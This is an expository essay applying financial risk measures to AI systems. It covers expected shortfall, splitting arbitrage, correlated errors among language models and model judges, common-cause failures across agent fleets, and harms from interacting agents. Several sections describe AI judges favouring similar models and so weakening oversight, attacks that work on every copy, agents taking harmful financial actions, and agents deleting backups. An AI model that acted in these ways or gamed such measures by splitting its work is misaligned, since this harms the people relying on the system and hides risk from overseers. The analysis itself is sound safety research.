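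The formula shows why subadditivity holds. When testers assess components separately, they use the worst model for each one. For the whole system they use a single model, which may not be the worst for every component, so the system's risk figure can't exceed the sum of the components' figures.

Testers can also use the formula to build their own coherent measure. Suppose they don't know how often attackers will plant instructions in the web pages that an agent reads, so they consider three models, with rates of one run in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. The agent's highest average loss across the three models is a coherent measure. Testers can add these figures across components as long as they use the same three models for every component. Embrechts and Wang point out the link between this kind of formula and stress testing.

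Every coherent measure that depends only on the probability distribution of the loss can be built from ES. According to a theorem stated by Righi and Moresco, each one is a worst case over weighted averages of ES at different confidence levels.

### Why convexity is not enough

Some researchers prefer a broader class, the convex risk measures. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with a weaker condition:

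$$\rho(\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y)\le\lambda\rho(X)+(1-\lambda)\rho(Y)\quad\text{for } 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

Under a convex measure, the risk of a mix is still no more than the weighted average of its parts' risks, but doubling a loss may more than double its risk. This suits catastrophes, since a disaster a hundred times as large may be more than a hundred times as bad. But small losses get disproportionately low figures, so when a large loss is split across components, their figures can add up to less than the risk of the whole.

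The best-known example is the entropic measure,

$$\rho_a(X)=\frac1a\ln\mathbb E[e^{aX}],$$

where a larger $a$ gives more weight to large losses. Take $a=0.1$ and a system that loses 100 on 1% of runs. Its score is $10\ln(0.99+0.01e^{10})$, or about 54. Now divide the work equally among a hundred copies of one agent, and suppose a shared flaw makes all of them fail on the same 1% of runs, each losing 1. Each copy scores $10\ln(0.99+0.01e^{0.1})$, or about 0.0105, so the scores add up to about 1.05. The system still loses 100 on 1% of runs. The average loss is 1, so splitting has removed nearly all of the extra weight that the measure gave to the tail. The 99% ES is 100 before the split, and the copies' ES figures still add up to 100 afterwards.

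Convex measures also have a worst-case formula, and it explains what went wrong:

$$\rho(X)=\max_{Q}\{\mathbb E_Q[X]-\alpha(Q)\}.$$

The penalty $\alpha(Q)$ is larger for models that depart further from the real probabilities. Under the entropic measure with $a=0.1$, the penalty for a model that makes the 1% failure certain is $10\ln 100$, or about 46. That model gives a value of $100-46=54$ for the undivided system, but $1-46=-45$ for an agent that can lose only 1. The agent's maximum therefore comes from a model very close to the real probabilities, and its score is barely above its average loss.

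When losses are independent, the entropic score of the total equals the sum of the separate scores. Tsanakas notes that when losses are positively dependent, the score of the total is at least as high as that sum, so adding can understate the risk when components tend to fail together. For the hundred components that each fail on 0.9% of runs, the scores sum to about 0.95, which is the system's score if they fail independently. If they all fail together, the system's score is 52.9.

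There is a way to repair the test. Convexity implies

$$\rho(L_1+\dots+L_n)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\rho(nL_i),$$

so testers can multiply every component's loss by $n$ before scoring it and then average the scores. In the example each copy is scored as though it could lose 100 and gets 54, and so does the system. Righi and Moresco work with a general version of this scheme, in which the whole is a weighted average of its parts, and find that splitting can't lower any convex measure. But testers would have to know $n$ in advance. A certificate for an agent in a system of 100 would not be valid in a system of 1,000.

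### How far splitting can lower the total

Tsanakas asks how the owner of a loss $X$ should divide it when the same convex risk measure $\rho$ sets the requirement for each part. For $n$ parts, an equal division is best. The total requirement is then $n\rho(X/n)$, which falls as $n$ grows, so the owner always has an incentive to split further. Measures that depend even slightly on the scale of losses create this incentive. It also arises when the owner starts with two businesses whose combined risk is lower than the sum of their separate risks.

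In the entropic example, the total score falls from 54 for the undivided loss to 18.1 for two parts, 1.7 for ten and 1.05 for a hundred. Tsanakas suggests that a fixed cost for each part would stop the splitting. If each part cost 0.1, the owner would stop at ten, because an eleventh would lower the total score by only 0.085. *Risk Sharing for Capital Requirements with Multidimensional Security Markets* (Liebrich and Svindland, 2018) studies a similar problem with transaction costs and subsidiaries that may be under different regulators. Costs probably restrain AI developers less than they restrain insurers, because an insurer has to set up another company, whereas a developer may only need to start another copy of a model.

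Wang classifies risk measures by how much splitting a loss can reduce the measured risk. For a measure $\rho$ and a loss $X$, let $\Psi(X)$ be the lowest total risk that dividing $X$ into any number of parts can achieve. Wang calls the reduction, $\rho(X)-\Psi(X)$, regulatory arbitrage. A measure is free of regulatory arbitrage if the reduction is always zero, and has limited arbitrage if it is always finite. The arbitrage is called unlimited if the reduction is infinite for some losses, and infinite if the reduction is infinite for every loss.

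Value at risk (VaR) has infinite arbitrage, which means that splitting a risk into parts can make the sum of the parts' VaRs as low as anyone likes. This requires parts that can gain as well as lose. For example, suppose there are 101 equally likely outcomes and 101 parts. Each part loses 100 in its own outcome and gains 1 in every other. The gains and losses cancel out in every outcome, but each part has a 99% VaR of −1 because its chance of a loss is just under 1%. The VaRs add up to −101, and scaling up the amounts lowers the total without limit. If components can only do harm, none of their VaRs can be negative, so the total can't fall below zero.

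Convex measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss have limited arbitrage, and they are free of it only if they are coherent. Wang also proves that for these measures $\Psi$ is the largest coherent measure that never exceeds $\rho$. For the entropic measure, $\Psi$ is the average loss, so a regulator who applied an entropic limit to every part and let developers split freely would in effect be regulating average loss.

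Weber advises regulators to replace VaR with a coherent or a convex measure. A convex measure stops firms from hiding their entire downside risk, since the average loss always remains. In the entropic example, though, splitting still hides 98% of the original score. Component thresholds, like the limits for trading desks, therefore need a coherent measure unless the testers scale up the losses first.

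### Objections to expected shortfall

Not everybody agrees that subadditivity is desirable. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues show in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* that it can allow a merger to increase the risk that losses exceed capital. Suppose two insurers each have an independent 1% chance of losing 1, and each holds capital equal to its 99% ES, which is 1. Neither ever runs short. If they merge, their joint ES is 1.01, so they can release almost half of their combined capital. If they do, they will be short by 0.99 whenever both losses occur. Dhaene and colleagues propose an extra condition to restrict this, which VaR satisfies at a suitable confidence level. Their argument is about how much protection a firm may give up after a merger, so it doesn't affect an operator who uses the sum of component figures as an upper bound. It would apply to an operator who measured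 a low ES for the whole system and then relaxed the component limits.

The ES guarantee is also useless, though still true, unless the loss has a finite mean. Real losses have a maximum, so their mean is finite, but with heavy tails the ES may depend on what maximum the tester assumes. Suppose a loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, for $x\ge1$. Raising its maximum from 1 million to 1 billion raises the 99% ES only from about 1,020 to about 1,710. But if the loss exceeds $x$ with probability $1/\sqrt{x}$, the same change raises the ES from 190,000 to 6.3 million. Testers should therefore state the maximum they assumed. It is easiest to defend if something enforces it, such as a spending limit on the agent's account.

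Even with a finite mean, ES depends heavily on the extreme tail. In a test of 10,000 runs, the worst 1% is 100 runs, so a single loss of 10 million adds about 100,000 to the estimated ES and may not change the VaR at all. Wang gives the example of two analysts who fit a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one to the same data. They will get similar VaR figures, but their ES figures may differ. Emmer and colleagues report a result by Cont, Deguest and Scandolo that subadditivity conflicts with robustness, meaning insensitivity to one added data point.

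Emmer and colleagues reply that very large losses in finance and insurance are real events, not data errors, and that insurers may record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer a definition of robustness based on small measurement errors, and ES meets it. Their argument also seems right for AI, where an incident that costs 10 million dollars is the kind of result testers are looking for.

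Cont, Deguest and Scandolo suggested a more robust alternative, range value-at-risk, which averages VaR over a band of confidence levels, such as 99% to 99.9%, and ignores more extreme losses. Weber shows that it has the same flaw as VaR. A loss of 100 on 1% of runs has a range value-at-risk of 100 for that band. If the loss is divided among ten parts, each responsible on a different 0.1% of runs, the range value-at-risk of every part is zero. Leaving out the extreme tail makes the estimate more stable, but it also means that splitting can move losses into the part of the tail that the measure ignores.

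For components that either fail or do no harm, ES is often more stable than VaR. When a component's failure probability rises past 1%, its 99% VaR jumps from zero to the full loss, but its ES barely changes. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst 1% of a sample converges to the true ES as the sample grows. But the usual estimate of VaR does not converge when a range of values all qualify as the 99% quantile.

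### Checking forecasts against later losses

The most technical objection to ES concerns backtesting, which means comparing risk forecasts with the losses that follow. If a component's 99% VaR forecasts are right and its losses vary smoothly, the loss should exceed the forecast on about 1% of runs. ES has no equally simple check, and Gneiting proved in 2011 that it lacks a related property called elicitability.

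A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best average score to whoever forecasts its true value. Wang describes how a regulator who can't inspect a firm's internal model could use this property by charging the firm a penalty based on the scoring rule. A firm that wanted to minimise the penalty would have to report honestly. A regulator of AI developers could be in the same position.

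A small example shows why no scoring rule works for ES alone. Agent A loses 1 on every run. Agent B loses 100 on one run in 10,000 and otherwise nothing. Both have a 99% ES of 1. If a router sends each job to A or B with equal probability, the ES of the result is about 1.5. If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of 1 would get the best average score for both A and B. Any forecast's average score for the mixture is the average of its scores for A and B, so 1 would also be the best forecast for the mixture, even though its actual ES is higher.

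The conflict is not peculiar to ES. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), the only coherent measures that are elicitable and depend only on the loss distribution are the expectiles. The expectile at level $\tau$ is the value $e$ for which

$$\tau\,\mathbb E[(X-e)^+]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb E[(e-X)^+].$$

At $\tau=0.99$, the average amount by which the loss exceeds the expectile $e$ is 1/99 of the average amount by which it falls short. Each of the hundred components has an expectile of about 0.47, so the total is about 47. Expectiles can be added safely, but unlike VaR and ES, they don't always add up exactly for comonotone losses. They can therefore show a diversification benefit even when the components always fail together. Emmer and colleagues compared the measures and did not find enough evidence to replace ES with expectiles generally.

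Several methods make ES easier to backtest. For backtesting, Emmer and colleagues propose replacing ES with VaR at four levels, each checked separately. This works as a test of forecasts, but a threshold based on the four levels would leave out losses above the highest one. They also point out that ES can be forecast in two steps, first VaR and then ES given that VaR. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, a later article (2016) cited in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), states its main result in its title, which means that a scoring rule can reward honest forecasts of the two figures together.

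The newest approach is e-backtesting, which treats a test as a series of bets. If $v$ is the VaR forecast and $r$ the ES forecast, the quantity

$$\frac{(X-v)^+}{(1-c)(r-v)}$$

averages exactly 1 when both forecasts are right, and more than 1 when the ES forecast is too low. This follows from the minimum formula in the proof of subadditivity. Testers start with a pot of 1 and stake part of it on every run. If the forecasts are right, the chance that the pot ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the testing goes on. For one of the hundred components, with forecasts of $v=0$ and $r=0.9$, a tester who stakes 1% of the pot each time would multiply it by 2.1 on every failure and by 0.99 on every harmless run. The pot stays level on average if the component fails on 0.9% of runs, and tends to grow if it fails twice as often.

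*On E-Backtesting* (2026) notes that earlier tests of ES often relied on restrictive assumptions, needed a fixed sample size or were accurate only for very large samples, and that e-backtesting avoids these problems. But a wrong VaR forecast can still make a sound ES forecast look too low. Wang and Yu (2026) remove the need for a VaR forecast in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*. One of their two methods assumes that losses are independent and follow the same distribution, which could suit repeated tests of a component that doesn't change. The other allows losses to depend on recent ones, but assumes a specific model with fixed parameters. Neither obviously suits a component that its developer keeps updating.

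The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has moved from VaR to ES in its market risk guidelines, despite the backtesting argument for keeping VaR.

### The measures compared

ES also belongs to a family called distortion measures. For a loss that is never negative, these have the form

$$\rho_g(X)=\int_0^\infty g(\Pr(X>x))\,dx,$$

where the function $g$ replaces each real probability with a distorted one. Weber states that such a measure is coherent exactly when $g$ is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. Suppose somebody cuts a failure with probability $p$ into two separate failures with probability $p/2$. The parts then count for $2g(p/2)$ instead of $g(p)$, and for a concave $g$ this is never less. For 99% VaR, $g$ is zero up to 1% and then jumps to 1, so small enough pieces count for nothing.

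Failure probabilities can be added across components, although they are not coherent risk measures, since doubling a loss doesn't double its probability. The chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. That sum bounds the system's failure probability only if every system failure involves a component failure. This may not hold, because many losses, each too small to count as a component failure, could add up to a large one.

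The table assumes that losses are never negative. Its third column gives the lowest total that somebody could reach by dividing a loss freely.

| Measure | Safe to add? | Lowest total after splitting | Elicitable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Yes, if the system fails only when a component does | The system's failure probability | Yes |
| VaR | No | Zero | Yes |
| Range value-at-risk | No | Zero | No |
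| ES | Yes | The system's ES | No |
| Concave distortion measures | Yes | The system's own figure | No, except the average loss |
| Expectiles with $\tau\ge 1/2$ | Yes | The system's expectile | Yes |
| Entropic measure | Not if components tend to fail together | The average loss | Yes |

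## How often do AI components fail together, and what does that do to the tail?

The sum of the components' expected shortfalls (ES) is a safe upper bound on the system's ES, but it was about 21 times too high for a hundred independent components. To use a lower figure, an operator needs evidence of how often components fail on the same runs. Catastrophes are too rare to provide this evidence, so researchers have mostly studied everyday mistakes, such as wrong answers to exam questions.

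### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. Each Helm question has three wrong options, and pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, against a third of the time for random guesses. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and pairs matched 42.3% of the time on average, against 12.7% for random guesses.

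Models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same architecture. But more accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared company and architecture. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in matching wrong answers, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A list of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to what components have in common.

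These figures describe cases where two models are both wrong. They matter when one model checks another, because comparing the answers reveals a mistake only if the answers differ. The tail of the system loss depends more on how often both models are wrong than on whether their wrong answers match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers both, which they call chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

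$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them. If the two models actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

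Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. They also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, and found that every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they say their results don't establish causation.

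Newer models also tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the models always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider comparison, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers as they were among Google's Gemini models (0.42 against 0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between the leading models and five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. A weaker checker may therefore miss different things from a strong one, though it also misses more.

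Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of independent models. For $n$ models with average error correlation $r$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Hossain and colleagues also tested a bank of ten judges, made by prompting each of the five small models in two styles. Their average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where models made rough estimates of quantities, errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. More models would hardly help, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7 here. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared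 with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one such agent alone (70.2%).

Using a different kind of checker doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster automated judges, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

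*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether agents' work met a list of requirements. The models' sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, and the study concludes that each model has its own pattern of errors. Low overlap doesn't show that the errors are independent, though. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both models make, two independent checkers that each err 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%. They would need error rates of about 28% to reach 16.1%. By the same measure, the error rates and joint errors that Hossain and colleagues report imply an overlap of more than 40%, so overlap seems to vary a lot between tasks.

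How much shared failure counts as excessive also depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are hard for every model, models that err independently on each question will still tend to miss the same ones. The same results may therefore show a lot of excess agreement before adjusting for difficulty and little afterward. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors to adjust for difficulty, and the leading models' correlation on the same benchmark barely changed. The adjustment doesn't matter for tail risk, because a joint failure does the same harm whatever caused it. It does matter for the remedy, since replacing one model won't help much with an input that is too hard for all of them.

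### Programs written separately

Software engineers argued about this forty years ago in the context of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs, in the hope that the teams' bugs will be unrelated. Knight and Leveson tested whether they are in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes come from a threatening missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs in 1984.

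The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only one failed on more than 0.3% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. For example, some programmers overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, but this fault made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Components can share a flaw without often failing together, because the rest of each program determines which inputs trigger the flaw.

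The experiment was small, with student programmers and one short program, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment enough that Knight and Leveson published a separate reply.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. The 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The AI programs and the students' programs had nearly the same total number of failures, about 19,000, so by this count the AI programs failed together less often. But the count doesn't show how many programs failed at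 a time, and a few inputs on which 20 programs fail would be worse than many on which two fail. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that their specification was not to blame.

Deliberately varying the components reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs gave 43% or 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, but less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Using two deliberately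 different formal languages reduced the rate at which two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design safety systems have long had the same difficulty with backup pumps and sensors. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. A standard way to allow for such events is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share $b$ of each component's failures comes from a common cause that makes all the components fail, and that the other failures are independent. If each component fails with a small probability $p$, two components fail together with probability

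$$\Pr(\text{both fail})\approx bp+\big((1-b)p\big)^2.$$

If two components each fail on 1% of runs and a common cause accounts for $b=10\%$ of those failures, they fail together on about 0.11% of runs, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Coincidence contributes about 0.008% and the common cause 0.1%, so it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the joint failures.

Multiplying failure probabilities underestimates joint failures by a larger factor as components become more reliable. If the failure rate falls to 0.01% and $b$ stays at 10%, the pair fails together about 1,000 times as often as independence predicts, because the rate of coincidental joint failures falls with the square of $p$, while the rate of common-cause failures falls only in proportion to $p$.

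For rare failures, $b$ is almost equal to the correlation between two components' failures, so measured correlations can be used to estimate it. Two components with failure probability $p$ and correlation $r$ fail together with probability $p^2+rp(1-p)$. For two judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, that is about 4.8%. This is 7.4 times the rate for independent judges, close to the ratio of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues measured. If the correlation stayed the same at a failure rate of 1%, the ratio would be 56.

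Nobody knows whether a value of $b$ measured on benchmarks would hold for much rarer failures. Errors on 8% of benchmark items may have quite different causes from failures on one run in 100,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The same difficulty makes $b$ hard to measure at those rates. The evidence rules out independence as a default assumption but doesn't provide a value of $b$ for catastrophes.

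### Correlation cuts both ways

The chance that at least one of two components fails is the sum of their failure probabilities minus the chance that both fail. If each component's failure probability stays fixed, an increase in the chance that both fail therefore reduces the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. In the beta-factor example, at least one component fails on about 1.89% of runs, compared with 1.99% if the components failed independently.

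Knight and Leveson's programs show the effect in real data. They counted 16,461 inputs on which at least one of the 27 versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 18,800 such inputs. So fewer inputs caused any failure than independence would predict, but ten times as many caused several versions to fail.

Correlation thus helps in a pipeline where any failure ruins the output, but hurts with backups, where the system fails only if all of them do. If three backups each fail on 1% of runs, all three fail together on one run in a million when they are independent, but on about one run in 1,000 when $b=10\%$. In the second case, the third backup adds almost no protection, because two already fail together nearly as rarely.

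The size of the worst loss depends on more than the correlation between pairs of components. Suppose a system has 100 components that each fail on 1% of runs, and each failure adds a loss of 1. The failures might be independent, or they might follow the beta-factor model with $b=10\%$. They might also depend on difficulty, with 10% of runs being hard and each component failing independently on 10% of the hard runs and never on the others. The average system loss is 1 per run in all three cases.

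| How failures are related | Two given components both fail | Runs with some loss | System's 99% VaR | System's 99% ES | System's 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 63.4% | 4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Common cause, $b=10\%$ | 0.11% | 59.5% | 4 | 13.9 | 100 |
| Hard runs | 0.10% | 10.0% | 14 | 15.5 | 19 |

The common cause makes a harmless run slightly more likely and leaves the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) unchanged, but it triples the 99% expected shortfall (ES). In the worst 0.1% of runs, every component fails. The hard runs produce almost the same rate of joint failure for any two components, but a loss near 100 is practically impossible because most components work even on a hard run. A tester who measured only how often pairs fail together could hardly distinguish the two patterns, and would need to count how many components fail on each run.

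Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with judges. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines objections to algorithmic monoculture, the reliance on one algorithm for decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice. It concludes that the commonly cited objections fail and that the others have some force but are not decisive against monoculture in general. In particular, Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are rejected everywhere. A job-market simulation by Kim and colleagues provides evidence to the contrary. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, about 20% of applicants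 got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if employers had picked applicants at random. Some of the agreement between employers was presumably correct, since they were all filling the same kind of job.

Hedden and Raghavan's conclusion is easier to accept for harms that add up across people, because correlation doesn't change the average loss. It is less relevant to catastrophes, which depend on how much goes wrong at once.

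### A floor that more agents can't lower

In a 2026 monograph, Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, use financial risk theory to work out how a common cause of failure affects a fleet of AI agents as the fleet grows. The monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views.

In their model, agent $k$ has the loss

$$L_k=a_kMB+\xi_k.$$

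A shared shock, such as a faulty update to the base model or an attack that works on every copy, occurs with probability $p$. $B$ is 1 if it occurs and 0 otherwise. $M$ is the size of the shock, and $a_k$ is how strongly it hits agent $k$, with an average of 1 across a large fleet. The agents' other losses, $\xi_k$, are independent of the shock and of each other, and each has mean $\mu$.

The average loss per agent in a fleet of $n$ is

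$$\bar L_n=\bar a_nMB+\bar\xi_n.$$

As $n$ grows, the average of the independent losses settles at $\mu$, by the law of large numbers, and $\bar a_n$ approaches 1. The average loss therefore approaches $MB+\mu$, which is still random because the whole fleet faces the same $B$. Its ES approaches the ES of that limit, since a small average change in a loss can only change its ES by a small amount. Scaling and shifting a loss scale and shift its ES, so the limit is $M$ times the ES of $B$, plus $\mu$. If $p\le 1-c$, the shock lies entirely within the worst $1-c$ of outcomes, and $B$ averages $p/(1-c)$ over them. Hence

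$$\mathrm{ES}_c(\bar L_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{Mp}{1-c}+\mu.$$

The expected loss is only $Mp+\mu$. Without a shared shock, the ES would fall all the way to $\mu$.

Suppose the shared shock has a probability of 0.5% and causes each agent to lose 100, and an agent's other losses average 0.1. As the fleet grows, the 99% ES per agent approaches $100\times0.005/0.01+0.1=50.1$, compared with an expected loss of 0.6. Adding agents can't bring the ES per agent below 50.1, because only the other losses average out. If those losses consist of a 1% chance of losing 10, a single agent has a 99% ES of about 55, so even an unlimited number of agents would reduce it by only about a tenth. Without the shared shock, the same agent's ES would be 10, and a large fleet would bring it down to almost 0.1.

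The shock is too rare for the 99% VaR to capture, so as the fleet grows, the VaR per agent approaches 0.1, which is below even the expected loss.

The result also applies when a fixed task is divided among many copies of one model. If each of $n$ copies does $1/n$ of the work and bears $1/n$ of the possible harm, the system loss is the average $\bar L_n$, and its ES can't fall below 50.1 however finely the developer divides the work. But if each new copy adds new work and new exposure, the ES of the total loss grows with the number of copies, and for 10,000 copies it would be about 501,000.

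Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulation with different numbers. For a fleet of 2,048 agents, the simulated ES was 0.752 and the formula gives 0.750. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) derives a related result for AI agents trading in a financial market, where correlated errors also don't average out as the number of agents grows.

Using several base models, the obvious remedy, may help less than one would expect. Suppose that half the fleet switches to a second model with its own independent 0.5% chance of a shock. Shocks now come about twice as often and are usually half as large. The worst 1% of outcomes still contains all of them, so the 99% ES stays at 50.1, but the 99.5% ES falls from 100.1 to about 50. With ten independent models, the 99% ES would be about 11. Real models share many of their errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

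The theorem assumes that agents don't affect one another, and contagion between them can add to the loss.

### A simulated fleet, and what it would take to calibrate it

Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a fleet of 256 agents handling customer operations for a financial firm. Each agent takes 12 consequential steps per run. In 3% of runs, something triggers an adversarial state. The chance of a harmful financial action then rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, less of the money is recoverable, and the damage spreads further. In the shared-model fleet, a common factor makes many agents enter this state together. The figures below are for recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. The totals are Nagaraj and Lee's per-agent amounts multiplied by 256.

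| Case | Per agent | 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent assessed alone | 2,245 dollars | 575,000 dollars |
| Fleet with a shared base model | 782 dollars | 200,000 dollars |
| Fleet of independent agents | 153 dollars | 39,000 dollars |
| Expected loss | 59 dollars | 15,000 dollars |

An operator who assumed independence would expect about a fifth of the risk that the shared-model fleet carries, while one who added up the agents' separate figures would overstate it almost threefold. In Nagaraj and Lee's figures, the amount per agent falls by 65% from 2,245 dollars, whereas it would not fall at all if the losses were fully comonotone. They describe the shared-model agents as nearly comonotone, but the fall contradicts their claim that such a fleet earns no credit for diversification.

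The gap between 153 and 782 dollars and the floor of 50.1 in the worked case both come from illustrative parameters. The floor would be 10.1 if the probability of the shock were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, and 100.1 if it were 1%. Calibrating the model for a real fleet would require estimates of how often shared shocks happen, how much harm they do, how strongly each agent is exposed, and how much agents lose for other reasons. The simulation also requires the chance of a harmful action at each step and the share of losses that is recoverable.

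Losses that agents suffer separately are easy to estimate because every agent adds data, but losses from shared shocks are not. If a firm watches 10,000 agents on one model for a day, it gets 10,000 observations of ordinary failures but only one of whether a shock hit the model. Nagaraj and Lee note that a firm may have seen only one fleet-wide event in its history, or none. Past frequencies are also a weak guide to attacks, because competent attackers try things that aren't in the record. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest that firms set the parameters for shared shocks using expert judgement and assumed stress scenarios, and test how much the result changes with them.

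Better records would help with the more common failures. To estimate $b$, an operator needs to know which components failed on each run and which base model each was using. Separate failure rates for each component don't include this information. Goel and colleagues similarly ask people who publish benchmark scores to release each model's answer to every question.

Even complete records of the total harm would not show why a fleet's losses rise together. The agents may share a model, one compromised agent may infect the others, or agents may copy each other under stress. Nagaraj and Lee say these three causes look alike in aggregate data, and propose separating them by experiment, for instance by varying which agents can send messages to which.

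## What if the harm arises from interaction between components?

The sum of the components' expected shortfalls (ES) is no longer a safe upper bound when components together cause harm that none of them causes alone.

Suppose one agent tidies a company's storage and deletes the backups on 1% of runs. A second agent maintains the live database and wipes it for a clean rebuild on 1% of runs. Either action alone does no harm, because the other copy of the data survives. If both happen on the same run, the company loses its data, which counts as a loss of 100.

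In separate tests neither agent ever causes a loss, so ES and every other coherent measure are zero for each agent. The system's ES depends on how often the two actions coincide. If they are independent, they coincide on 0.01% of runs, and the 99% ES is $100\times0.0001/0.01=1$. If one trigger, such as a full disk, prompts both actions on the same 1% of runs, the ES is 100. In both cases the component figures are correct and add up to zero, and the system's 99% value-at-risk (VaR) is also zero because at least 99% of runs are harmless.

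Subadditivity doesn't help here, because the lost data isn't part of either component's loss.

Testers could restore an upper bound by testing each agent as if the other had already acted. The first agent would then cause a loss of 100 on 1% of runs and have an ES of 100. Since the company can't lose its data unless the first agent acts, 100 is a valid bound for the pair. But testers have to know which actions by other components make each component dangerous, and 100 components form 4,950 pairs. If any two of 100 agents could cause the loss together, and each acted independently on 1% of runs, the loss would occur on 26.4% of runs, even though every agent would pass its own test with a score of zero.

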